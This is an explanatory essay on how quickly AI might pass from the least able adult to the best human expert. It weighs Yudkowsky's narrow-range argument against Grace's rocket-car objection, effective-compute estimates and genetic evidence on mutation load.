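# How quickly AI passes through the human range of ability, and whether that takes deliberate design

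## What the human range is and what it means to cross it

The human range of ability is the span of performance between the least able healthy adult and the best human expert, either on a single task or across cognitive tasks in general. An artificial intelligence (AI) enters the range when it first matches the people at the bottom and leaves it when it first beats the people at the top. The calendar time between those two events is the transit time, and forecasters disagree about how long it is for general ability. Some argue that people differ so little from one another, compared with the difference between people and mice, that a machine should pass from the bottom of the range to the top almost at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, illustrated this view with a line on which the "village idiot" and Einstein stand nearly side by side. Others point to games such as chess, where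 programs took decades to go from amateur play to world-champion level. People also disagree about whether AI will cross the range as a by-product of ordinary progress or only if engineers set out to build something above it.

### The two ends

Chess is the clearest example of a range on one task, because Elo ratings, which are based on players' results against each other, put everyone on a single scale. A beginner is rated around 800 and the world champion around 2800, according to *The range of human intelligence*, an overview by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress.

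The bottom of the human range depends on who is counted. Someone in a coma fails at almost every cognitive task, and AI Impacts suspects that people's abilities span everything from complete incapacity to championship level. If everyone counted, the range would start at zero for most tasks and AI would have entered it long ago, which is why the range is restricted to healthy adults. Even among healthy adults, training matters. One who has never seen a chessboard cannot play a legal game, while a beginner rated 800 has already learned something. Many comparisons implicitly use the median professional, who falls between the untrained adult and the best player alive, as their human standard. A claim that AI went from human level to superhuman in two years therefore means little unless the speaker specifies which human level was the starting point.

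General ability has no scale like Elo, and researchers place "human level" at different points. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is some way above the bottom of the human range but still inside it. The Levels of AGI scale, summarised in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), has several thresholds. "Competent" AI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" AI the 90th and "virtuoso" AI the 99th. Because the comparison group is skilled adults, even the lowest of these thresholds is well above the level of an untrained person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reserves "superintelligence" for systems more capable than large organisations of people. No individual is that capable, so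 an AI could exceed the human range without being superintelligent by this definition.

Forecasts of when AI will match humans can shift by decades depending on how the question defines that point. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. The second question was about when machines could feasibly do every occupation, whether or not anyone adopted them.

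Timing a crossing of the human range also requires a rule for when it starts and ends. The crossing runs from the first system at the bottom of the range to the first system above the top, even if those are different systems. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a discussion post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore does not count it as a crossing when AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, taught itself to play at superhuman strength within hours. The first chess and Go programs to play at the level of a weak human came decades earlier. The hours of self-play measure one program's training, after other people had spent years finding out how to build such a program. The post concedes that the self-play leap may still be the better guide to how a future transformative system would cross the range.

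The rule is harder to apply to general ability, because an AI can beat the best humans at some tasks and fail at others that ordinary people find easy.

### Performance, effort and time

People who call the range wide or narrow often have different quantities in mind. One is performance, such as the 2,000 Elo points that separate a beginner from the champion in chess. Another is development effort, by which AI Impacts means the difficulty of building a machine that performs at a given level. A third is calendar time, which depends as much on how hard and how well people work as on how difficult the job is. A gap that is large by one measure may be small by another. For example, a chess program that gets a minute per move instead of a second will play much better without any further design work.

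For forecasting, the width of the range is best understood as development effort: how much more work it takes to build a machine at the top than a machine at the bottom. Transit time then follows from a division:

transit time = width of the range (in development effort) ÷ rate of progress (development effort per year)

The same relation is contained in an equation from *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. As given in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. The time for each small step up is therefore recalcitrance divided by optimization power, and adding up these times from the bottom of the human range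 to the top gives the time to cross it. If optimization power stays constant, that time equals the total effort needed for all the steps (the width) divided by the effort applied per year (the rate).

A quick crossing can therefore come from a narrow range or from fast progress, and we cannot tell which from the transit time alone. If the range is narrow, AI will cross it quickly even at a modest pace of research. If the range is wide and the crossing is quick only because of heavy investment of money and talent, a fall in investment would lengthen the crossing in proportion. The history of chess is ambiguous in the same way, since decades of improvement could mean a wide range or slow progress.

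### Effective compute

Bostrom's two quantities have no units, and AI Impacts does not propose a formal unit for development effort. The closest measure in current use is effective compute. Developers improve AI partly by using more computation for training and partly by finding better algorithms, which get the same result from less computation. Effective compute combines both into one number, the amount of computation the older methods would have needed to match the new system. The computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network that set a record on a standard test in 2012, has since fallen by a factor of about three a year. A developer whose hardware never changed would therefore still have about tripled its effective compute each year.

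Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold, or one order of magnitude, a year, which compounds to a thousandfold in three years. They multiply three yearly factors: computation per dollar grows about 1.5 times, investment in hardware about 2.5 times, and algorithmic efficiency about 3 times. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. They call this estimate conservative, and also cite a sixfold estimate for algorithms, which would raise the product to about 22.

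The time AI takes to cross the human range is the width of the range divided by the rate of progress. If the range were four orders of magnitude wide, a figure chosen only for illustration, the crossing would take four years at one order of magnitude a year. With only the 1.5-fold yearly gain in hardware, and no growth in investment or improvement in algorithms, it would take about 23 years. The rate can also change during the crossing. If progress runs at one order of magnitude a year for the first half of the range, then quadruples because AI has begun to do much of the AI research, the second half takes six months and the whole crossing takes two and a half years.

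Effective compute is an imperfect proxy for effort. It works well when a new method does with less computation what an old method could have done with more, but it is undefined when no amount of computation would have let the old method match the new one. A range that looks a few orders of magnitude wide could therefore include a step that is impossible without a new idea.

### Standard deviations, and what they mean in a profession

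Effective compute describes what goes into an AI. To measure how far it moves the AI through the human range, we also need a measure of how much people's abilities vary, usually the standard deviation (SD). Test scores often roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which about 84% of people score less than one SD above the average and about 98% score less than two SDs above it.

*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, converts standard deviations into ranks in a profession of two million people.

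| Position in the profession | Approximate rank among 2,000,000 |
|---|---|
| Median | 1,000,000 |
| +1 SD | 300,000 |
| +2 SD | 50,000 |
| +3 SD | 2,700 |
| +4 SD | 63 |
| +5 SD | just above the best |

Equal steps in SDs are very unequal steps in rank. Moving from +1 to +2 SD cuts the number of people who are better by a factor of about seven, and moving from +3 to +4 SD cuts it by a factor of more than forty. A high percentile can therefore still be far below the best. The 99th percentile, where the Levels of AGI scale puts its "virtuoso", is only about 2.3 SDs above the median. In this profession, 20,000 people would still be better, and more than half the distance in SDs from the median to the best of them would remain.

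The table's five SDs also cover only the upper part of the human range, because they start at the median member of a profession, who has trained for the work and kept at it. The number of SDs between that person and an untrained adult depends on the profession, and for work such as surgery or theorem-proving it may not be meaningful.

Redwood Research guesses that each order of magnitude of effective compute is worth about 1.2 SDs, and it puts recent progress at about 1.2 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, AI would cross the five SDs from the median professional to the best, or about 4.2 orders of magnitude, in about three and a half years. The essay rightly attaches "huge error bars" to the 1.2 SDs, because the figure relies on a few comparisons between successive models, among them OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on exams where the human spread is known. A different method, based on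 the correlation between brain size and IQ in people, gives between two and six SDs per order of magnitude, which would shorten the crossing to between eight months and two years. The essay gives this method less weight than the record of actual AI systems, but the two methods differ by up to a factor of five on the width of the range, and therefore on the time AI would take to cross it.

The bell curve is an assumption, and the same essay offers an alternative based on rank. In that version, each order of magnitude of effective compute improves an AI's rank among professionals twentyfold, at least once it is in the top quarter. The share of people still ahead of the AI therefore shrinks by the same factor each time, whereas in the SD version the factor grows. An AI starting from the top quarter needs about 4.4 orders of magnitude to reach first place in the rank version and about 3.6 in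 the SD version, a difference of about eight months at the current pace. Redwood Research expects the rank version to be more accurate near the top of the human range, where past AI has progressed more slowly than the SD version would predict, and the SD version to be more accurate above it.

### Transit and takeoff

The transit is easy to confuse with takeoff, the period from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one.

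The transit through the human range and the takeoff cover different intervals. Bostrom's takeoff begins when a machine matches a representative adult and ends when its intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. The transit begins earlier, at the level of the least able adult, and ends at the level of the best expert, so the two overlap only between the ordinary adult and the best expert. AI could spend ten years inside the human range and then far exceed it within months, or it could pass through the range quickly and slow down just above it. Evidence about the speed of one interval is therefore weak evidence about the other unless something links their speeds, which is the subject of the takeoff models.

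Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses the word differently from Bostrom. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Sarma and colleagues point out that the same takeoff can be fast under one definition and slow under the other if capabilities rise quickly inside laboratories before anyone deploys them. AI Impacts adds that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened at all are generally ambiguous.

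How long AI takes to cross the human range determines how long it stays useful without being dominant. During that period, people can use it while some of them are still skilled enough to check its work. In a comment on *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, one forecaster singles out a late part of this period, from AI that can triple the labour going into research and development to AI that makes top human scientists obsolete without being much smarter than they are. The speed of the crossing also affects how much warning society gets. A slow crossing gives the public and governments time to watch machines overtake novices, then ordinary professionals, then specialists, and to change laws and jobs along the way. A fast one may be over before an inquiry has reported. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a study of what very rapid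 AI progress would demand of society, raises the concern that decisions would have to be made far faster than human institutions were built to make them. Secrecy can take away the warning even when the crossing is slow, since outsiders can only react to the systems they see.

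## The argument that the human range is narrow

Yudkowsky made the argument in *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay about a diagram he used in his lectures. He wrote that we picture intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein because we only deal with other people. His own line is much longer, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near its left end. The two humans almost touch, and the line extends far beyond Einstein. He contrasted this with a scale that Carl Shulman, another writer on the future of AI, had noticed some academics using. That scale spaces seven minds evenly, from the mouse through the average human and the college professor to Einstein, which puts the village idiot twice as far from Einstein as from the mouse.

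In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed a similar expectation by comparing AI progress to a train journey. Human-level AI is a station called Humanville, superhuman AI is the next stop a short way further on, and the train may pass through Humanville without slowing down. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander used Yudkowsky's diagram to make a forecast. He argued that if the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, we should distrust any timeline in which AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, then takes about ten years for each step through the human levels.

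### From similar brains to a quick crossing

Written out as premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. Human brains are nearly alike in design.
2. When two designs are nearly alike, building one takes little more development effort than building the other.
3. The human range is therefore narrow in development effort, and it looks wide only because we spend our lives comparing people with one another.
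4. AI improves at a steady rate, so it will cross this narrow range quickly.

The best argument that human brains are alike comes from evolutionary biology. In a draft of the 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) imagines a biological adaptation with ten necessary parts, each needing its own gene. If half the population carries each gene, independently of the others, only one individual in 1,024 has all ten. A gene that helps only when the other nine are present gives almost no advantage while they so rarely occur together. Complex machinery can therefore evolve only if nearly every member of the species has the parts it depends on. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. By the same reasoning, Einstein did not have some complex mental organ that other people lack.

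The 2008 essay relies on a weaker version of the point, that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. One early reader replied that a mouse has them too. A list of shared parts therefore cannot place Einstein close to the village idiot without also placing him close to the mouse. Another reader accepted that people share the machinery for language, understanding other minds and everyday physics, but doubted that the similarity extends to deliberate reasoning. Deliberate reasoning depends on techniques that cultures developed over centuries and that some people practise every day and others hardly at all. Whether a skill comes from genes or education makes little difference to someone building an AI, because the machine has to acquire it either way.

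The argument depends mostly on the claim that it takes little development effort to get from one mind to another of similar design. In the essay, Yudkowsky asserts this more than he argues for it, and he speaks of the "brain-design-distance" between two minds as if it also measured that effort. AI Impacts objects that a working machine and the same machine with a broken part are also nearly identical in design, but we can learn little from that similarity about how hard it is to improve the working one.

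Yudkowsky argues that the range looks wide because of what we are used to measuring. Scores on different intelligence tests correlate, and psychologists call the common factor behind them *g*. Yudkowsky compares *g* to millimetre differences in height among a species of giants, and contrasts it with general intelligence, the capacity that all humans have and lizards do not. He is right that these tests cannot measure how large the human spread is compared with anything else, because the spread itself sets the unit: one IQ point is a fifteenth of a standard deviation of human scores. But for the same reason the tests are not evidence that the spread is small, and Yudkowsky assumes that it is when he compares the differences to millimetres.

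The final premise requires only steady progress. If the human range were, for example, a fiftieth of the distance from mouse to chimpanzee, and AI had taken ten years to cover that distance, it would cross the human range in about ten weeks, even if AI contributed nothing to its own improvement. Yudkowsky also expected AI to speed up its own development, but that is a separate reason for a quick crossing. The premise would fail if progress slowed within the human range, as it might for systems that learn by imitating people.

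### Room above humans and the time to cross

The diagram contains two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that abilities far beyond those of the best humans are possible. The other is that AI will quickly go from the level of the village idiot to that of Einstein.

Much of Yudkowsky's evidence supports the claim that there is room above human ability, and it could be true however much or little Einstein differed from the village idiot. In *My Childhood Role Model*, he writes that the human brain evolved for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat, and that it needs its full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. In the 2008 chapter, he notes that the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, about half a millionth of the speed of light. He concludes that physics would allow a brain that ran a million times faster, which would do a year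 of thinking in 31 seconds.

AI could cross the human range slowly even if there is enormous room above it. Suppose crossing the range takes five units of development effort, and getting from there to the limits of what is possible takes another 500. On a diagram drawn to scale, the human range would be about 1% of the line, and Einstein would look as close to the village idiot as Yudkowsky drew him. At one unit of effort a year, AI would still take five years to cross the range, and at a tenth of that pace it would take fifty. Chess roughly fits this pattern, since programs took decades to get from amateur to champion level and improved a great deal afterwards. A crossing can also be fast when there is no room above humans. Many people learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a programmer can take a program from hopeless to unbeatable in an afternoon, but the program can't then become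 better than those people.

People who made this argument often predicted that AI would cross the human range very quickly. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky predicted a fast, local jump in AI capability, where "fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a moderate takeoff, in which AI is still less intelligent than a smart adult in late 2065 and far smarter than Einstein in 2066, and a fast one, in which the change takes days or weeks. In the moderate scenario, AI already has roughly the abilities of a young child in 2047. Alexander does not say when it passes the least able adult, so crossing the whole human range could take anything from about a year to nearly twenty.

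### Ratios between the best and the worst

Before the essay appeared, Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had objected to the claim that the range is narrow. He saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement partly to having grown up on science fiction about planet-sized computers, which meant he never thought of a human as the far end of the scale. He admits that arguing from fiction is a fallacy. His reply also doesn't answer the objection, because Einstein could be a long way from the village idiot even if planet-sized computers are possible.

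A more direct test is to take abilities that have a natural zero and a natural unit, such as running speed, and divide the best performance by the worst. The psychologist David Wechsler did this in 1935, comparing the best person in a thousand with the worst in a thousand. In a normal distribution, they are about three standard deviations above and below the average. For many abilities the ratio was between about 2 and 3. People who think the human range is narrow take this as evidence that all humans share the same basic design.

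Measures of achievement give much larger ratios. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study in which the physicist William Shockley found that a laboratory's top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as its least productive ones, who were also the most numerous. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored 0 and someone scored 100, so the ratio of best to worst has no finite value. Both comparisons leave out most people, because they include only those good enough to work or compete in the field.

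But output can exaggerate differences in ability. If a piece of research takes six steps and one scientist is 1.5 times as good as another at each, the advantages multiply and the better scientist produces about eleven times as much. Circumstances also affect output. In *Einstein's Superpowers*, Yudkowsky argues that Einstein could easily have ended up as a brilliant man nobody remembers if he had chosen a less important problem, given up after a few years, or if someone else had solved it first.

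Whether the human range looks wide or narrow depends more on the choice of scale than on the choice between Wechsler's and Shockley's figures, even though the two seem to support opposite sides. On a linear scale that starts at zero, a best-to-worst ratio of 3 means that the human range covers two thirds of the distance from zero to the best human, and a ratio of 10 means that it covers nine tenths, so the range looks wide either way. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal multiples, a ratio of 3 covers about half an order of magnitude and a ratio of 10 covers one. Both are narrow compared with the six orders of magnitude between a human brain and Yudkowsky's million-fold faster one.

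An experiment from the 1960s makes the same point with animals included. The task was the oddity problem, in which the subject has to find the odd one out in a set of objects. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn it, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. The results support quite different pictures depending on how we count:

| Way of counting | Chimpanzee to young child | Young child to best humans |
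|---|---|---|
| Trials saved | 550 | 622 |
| Ratio of trials needed | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| Gain in tasks learned per 1,000 trials | 0.55 | 5.9 |

The two steps are nearly the same size when measured by trials saved. On a logarithmic scale of trials, the step from the child to the best humans is about three times as long as the other, and by speed of learning it is almost eleven times as long. The numbers come from one old study, and a young child is not the least able adult, so they do not measure the human range. Still, the same performances can put Einstein close to the village idiot or far from him, depending on the scale.

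The underlying problem, which Anna Salamon, who works on training people to reason better, identified in a comment on the 2008 essay, is that the diagram could show either design effort or accomplishment. She thought the distance from chimpanzee to human was obviously far greater than the distance between two humans if measured in design effort, because the genetic differences took so much longer to evolve. She found this less obvious for accomplishment, especially on a linear scale.

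Yudkowsky agreed that the scales were different in principle but doubted that they diverged as much as his critics thought. Anyone can make Einstein look as remote as they like, he said, by choosing a biased enough scale, such as the number of times a mind has invented general relativity. He wanted to measure the capacity that produces achievements rather than the achievements themselves. To separate the two, he imagined a virus that kills enough clever people to lower the whole distribution of intelligence by one standard deviation. The next generation would still have physicists. Some of them would be people who in our world manage a fast-food restaurant, but they would have grown up thinking of themselves as bright and been educated accordingly.

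The thought experiment is a good reason to think that schooling and social roles magnify small differences in ability, but it is less convincing as evidence that the differences are small. A society can fill its physics departments with whoever is available, but the new physicists might not make the same discoveries.

The ratio between people's performances does not measure design effort, so neither Wechsler's small ratios nor Shockley's large ones show how hard it is for AI to cross the human range. Evolutionary time is a closer measure of effort, but engineers search for designs differently from natural selection, and abilities that evolved easily may be hard to engineer.

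### What Yudkowsky conceded in 2025

In 2025 a user of the social network X wrote that the biggest lesson of the past few years was that the diagram's tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". In his defense, he said he had won the clear bet that his peers offered against him on the question, presumably his bet with Christiano about whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He added that the distance was less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024.

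Seven per cent of 75 years is about five years. This is a fair objection to the view that the human range makes up most of the path to advanced AI, but the figure is a share of calendar time, and the original argument was about effort. Far more money, computation and talent went into AI in the early 2020s than in the 1950s. If effort had grown by 10% a year throughout, a rate chosen only for illustration, the last five years would contain about 38% of the 75-year total. The human range could therefore take only a few years to cross and still account for a large share of the effort.

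The five-year figure also fits badly with the claim about GPT-4o and o1. If AI reached the bottom of the human range only in 2024, most of those five years came before the crossing began. In that case, 2025 was too early to know how long the crossing would take or to concede very much.

Whether five years is a short time depends on what people had expected. A former employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, recalled understanding the claim to be that, within days, weeks or months, AI would go from being almost incapable of intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity. Many of the predictions made in that circle depended on a change that fast. A crossing that takes several years is clearly too slow to fit that expectation. Another participant in the same discussion disagreed, saying that even another ten years, including a long slump in AI research,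 would look to him almost like a vertical line.

The discussion also covered what the diagram had claimed. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote that he had long considered the diagram the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being wrong about how AI would go. Adam Scholl, another forum member, asked what evidence he meant. Scholl had read the essay as saying that familiar differences in intelligence tell us little about how large differences could be in principle, which he said nothing in recent AI had refuted. Shlegeris accepted the correction and said he had been sloppy. He had taken the diagram as a claim about how long, hard or expensive it would be to get from one level to the next.

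Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris that he had nothing to take back. He said his admission was about how long it takes to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and that he had not thought anyone was discussing the space above Einstein. He had therefore withdrawn part of the diagram's claim about time but kept its claim about the space above. Scholl's reading fits the essay, which gives no dates for the crossing, but Shlegeris's reading matches what Yudkowsky says he got wrong.

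The word "apparently" qualifies his statement. One participant questioned whether current systems belong at the village idiot's level at all, since their abilities are too uneven for any single point on the line to describe them. On this view, the years language models have spent performing at human levels may be weak evidence about how a different kind of AI would cross the range.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares still think a sudden jump is possible. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, suggests that AI may lack only a few components, perhaps long-term memory and the ability to keep learning, and that something will "click" once engineers supply them. AI could then cross the human range quickly despite a slow start. This argument differs from the 2008 one because it depends on missing components rather than on the likeness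 between Einstein and the village idiot, and it would work equally well if human brains varied a great deal.

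## What similar brains show about the difficulty of design

The argument for a narrow human range is that human brains are similar, so it should take little development effort to get from a weak mind to a strong one. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, an essay for AI Impacts, Grace (2015) agrees that human brains are similar but rejects the conclusion. She argues that the smartest people could have better copies of the same brain design rather than a better design.

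### Rocket cars and dead brains

Grace asks us to imagine a yard of rocket cars that all look much the same, though some can do a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. You are building your own car, which is still slower than the slowest of them. Because the rocket cars are so alike, you expect that once your car reaches two miles an hour, it will soon be doing hundreds.

The expectation is wrong because a rocket car with a broken fuel tank already contains almost all the design work that went into a fast one. An ordinary car contains none of that work, even if it moves at the same speed as the broken rocket car. Grace estimates that someone who knows how rocket cars work could fix the broken one in an afternoon, while getting from an ordinary car to a fast rocket car would take two centuries.

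An AI that performs like a cognitively impaired person is comparable to the home-made car. If we had the weaker of two human brains and understood it, its similarity to the stronger one might indicate how hard it would be to turn one into the other. That similarity is much less informative about how hard it would be to improve an AI that gets the same test score by other means.

Grace also offers a reductio in which the human range includes people with any degree of impairment, and even dead people. A dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, so if AI moved quickly between the ability levels of similar brains, it should have passed the living brain's level soon after the dead one's. AI passed the dead brain's level years ago, and no such leap followed. A defender of the original argument can object that the human range includes only healthy adults. But the defender has to justify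 excluding the dead brain by how well its parts work, and Einstein's brain may differ from the village idiot's in that respect too.

Grace concludes only that the similarity of the two brains is not a good reason to expect that an engineer could easily get from the weaker mind to the stronger one. It could still be easy, so this argument does not show that the human range is wide.

### Mutation load

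Grace adds that mutation load, the harmful mutations each person carries, is a reason to expect people to differ in intelligence no matter how hard intelligence is to design.

Every generation brings new mutations. A random change to a working part usually does harm if it has any effect, and intelligence depends on so many genes that *The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* describes it as a large target for mutations. If lower intelligence reduces the number of surviving children, natural selection removes the mutations that cause it. But selection is slow when each mutation does little harm, so harmful mutations accumulate until selection removes them as fast as new ones appear, a state biologists call mutation-selection balance.

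A simple model gives the size of the stock. Suppose each child receives on average *U* new mutations that slightly lower intelligence, and selection removes a fraction *s* of the existing ones in each generation. If the average person carries *n* of them, the number stops changing when removals equal arrivals:

*s* × *n* = *U*, so *n* = *U* / *s*

If one new mutation arises for every two children and selection removes 1% of them each generation, the average person would carry 50. The number would vary by chance from person to person, and if the mutations are independent, its standard deviation is the square root of the average, here about seven. If each mutation lowered IQ by one point, mutation load alone would produce a standard deviation of about seven IQ points, roughly half of what tests find. These inputs are invented, but the formula contains only the rate of new mutations, the strength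 of selection and the harm done by each mutation. The spread would therefore be the same whether improving on the human design were trivial or impossible.

Grace allows that the spread in intelligence among people would be some evidence of how hard design is if the harm from a single mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent human. She adds that we could draw firmer conclusions if we knew more about where the variation comes from.

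### The genetic evidence

Geneticists now know much more about the sources of that variation than they did in 2015. Selection keeps harmful mutations rare, so if mutation load contributes to it, rare genetic variants should tend to lower intelligence, especially in genes where selection acts strongly against damage.

*The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) used genetic data from about 455,000 participants in UK Biobank, a long-running health study. It found that people with a larger number of rare variants that disrupt proteins had, on average, less schooling, slower reactions and lower scores for verbal and numerical reasoning. An earlier study, *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants*, found no such link, but it covered only about 36,000 rare variants in two much smaller groups.

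van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*, identified 26 genes in which rare variants are associated with the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The association was negative for all 26. They put the effect of a rare variant in these genes at about 0.25 to 1 SD, whereas a common variant typically shifts the score by less than 0.1 SD. Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026), in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, also report that damage to a gene lowers scores more if selection against such damage has been stronger. These variants are fairly close to Grace's broken fuel tanks.

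There is less evidence that the most intelligent people have special biological features. *A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation* compared 1,409 people whose IQs were above 170 with 3,253 ordinary people and found no single protein-altering variant that was reliably associated with very high intelligence. Fewer rare variants were associated with very high intelligence than chance would predict, which makes sense if rare variants usually do harm.

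But the genes known to impair cognition when damaged explain little of the variation among adults. Even the most frequently damaged of the 26 genes was damaged in only 219 of about 438,000 people. Malawsky and colleagues cite an estimate that rare variants in all protein-coding genes together account for about 1% of the differences in adult cognitive performance. In their own data on 6,495 British children, the association between rare variants and IQ at age four was almost four times as strong near the bottom of the IQ distribution as near the top. By age 16, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between the two ends.

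Rare variants outside the coding genes add to the total, but it is unclear by how much. Hill, Arslan and colleagues (2018), in *Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects on intelligence*, studied about 20,000 Scots, many of them related. They estimated that more than half of the genetic variation in intelligence comes from variants that standard genetic tests capture poorly, including rare ones, and they considered a large contribution from rare variants consistent with mutation-selection balance. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, analysed the whole genomes of 347,630 people for 34 traits and diseases. On average, rare variants accounted for 20% of the heritability estimated from families, and common variants for 68%. This makes it less likely that rare mutations account for most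 of the genetic variation in intelligence, but it does not refute Hill and colleagues, because intelligence may differ from the average trait.

Most of the genetic variation among ordinary adults therefore probably comes from many common variants with tiny effects. Some of these may be slightly harmful mutations that selection has been too weak to remove. Hill and colleagues note that mutation-selection balance would leave few common variants with large effects, and researchers have found few. Other common variants may do no overall harm.

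Grace's main objection holds either way, because a person with many favourable common variants still has the ordinary human design. But the comparison with a broken fuel tank fits less well, since most of the difference between two healthy adults looks more like tuning than repair, and engineers can also tune machines.

### Alexander's other explanations

Alexander was once convinced by Yudkowsky's diagram, which shows the differences between people as small beside the gap between mouse and human. He wrote *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* after Grace showed him that programs had taken decades to get from mediocre to brilliant in one field after another. He thought mutation load could explain the differences between people, but not why progress was so slow if those differences are as small as the diagram shows.

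One alternative is that human brains evolved for other work and do tasks like chess very inefficiently. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she has to build one out of blocks inside the game, and it does only a few operations a second however fast the computer is. Weak chess players may be using their brains in this roundabout way, while strong players may have found how to use more of the brain's power. Calculating prodigies may have done the same for arithmetic.

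If Alexander is right about this, the human range should be wide in chess and arithmetic, where the worst performers are almost as bad as possible. It should be narrow in tasks that use the brain as it evolved, such as recognising objects and moving among them. He thought driving was such a task, but in 2017 he also thought self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best. He took this as evidence against the explanation. The evidence is fairly weak, since driving also requires people to learn traffic rules and judge speeds their ancestors never encountered.

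Another possibility is that only an AI's overall performance falls in the human range, while its individual skills lie above or below it. A self-driving car may have far better reflexes than any person but handle ice or a stray animal badly, so that its overall record falls between those of good and bad human drivers. Such an AI would seem to stay in the human range until engineers fixed its weakest skills, and might beat everyone soon afterwards. Alexander accepted that AI abilities are uneven but found it surprising that the strengths and weaknesses so often average out to a human level. One of his readers suggested that this is a selection effect, because people only hold contests between humans and computers in tasks where both have a chance, which excludes tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

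Alexander's last explanation is that the human range really is enormous. He imagines a "zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Every human is far above the chimpanzee, but most of the scale lies within the human range. An AI project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's 20 points and continued at the same rate would need 37.5 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein.

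Alexander looked for support in brain size. In one sample of 46 men, brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, and chimpanzee brains are between 275 and 500. The largest and smallest human brains in the sample therefore differ by 450 cubic centimetres, not much less than the 550 between the smallest human brain and the largest chimpanzee brain. Alexander called brain size a very weak proxy for intelligence, and thought it might understate the human spread because most harmful mutations would make a brain less efficient rather than smaller.

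If the human range is enormous, AI should take a long time to cross it in areas such as common sense and scientific planning, as it did in chess. But Alexander worried that if evolution raised human intelligence so far above the chimpanzee's in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compared it to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen. AI could then cross even an enormous range quickly, because large gains in performance would take little development effort. He conceded that the AI of 2017 did not behave like this, since better chess engines and self-driving cars still took a lot of work.

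### Trained models also share a design

The best reply to Grace is that AI developers may already have the equivalent of a rocket car. Most current language models differ in size, training data and many smaller adjustments, but they have broadly the same architecture and go through similar training. This is true of Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, yet GPT-5 is much more capable. If the first AI to reach the bottom of the human range has essentially the same design as the first to reach the top, it is more like the crawling rocket car than the home-made one. Small changes might then be enough to take it across the human range.

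Grace's distinction between a design and a copy holds under this reply, but her analogy assumes that whoever builds the weak machine still has to invent the strong one. That assumption was natural in 2015, because the programs for chess, Go and poker all used different algorithms, but it is less natural now that developers improve one general method.

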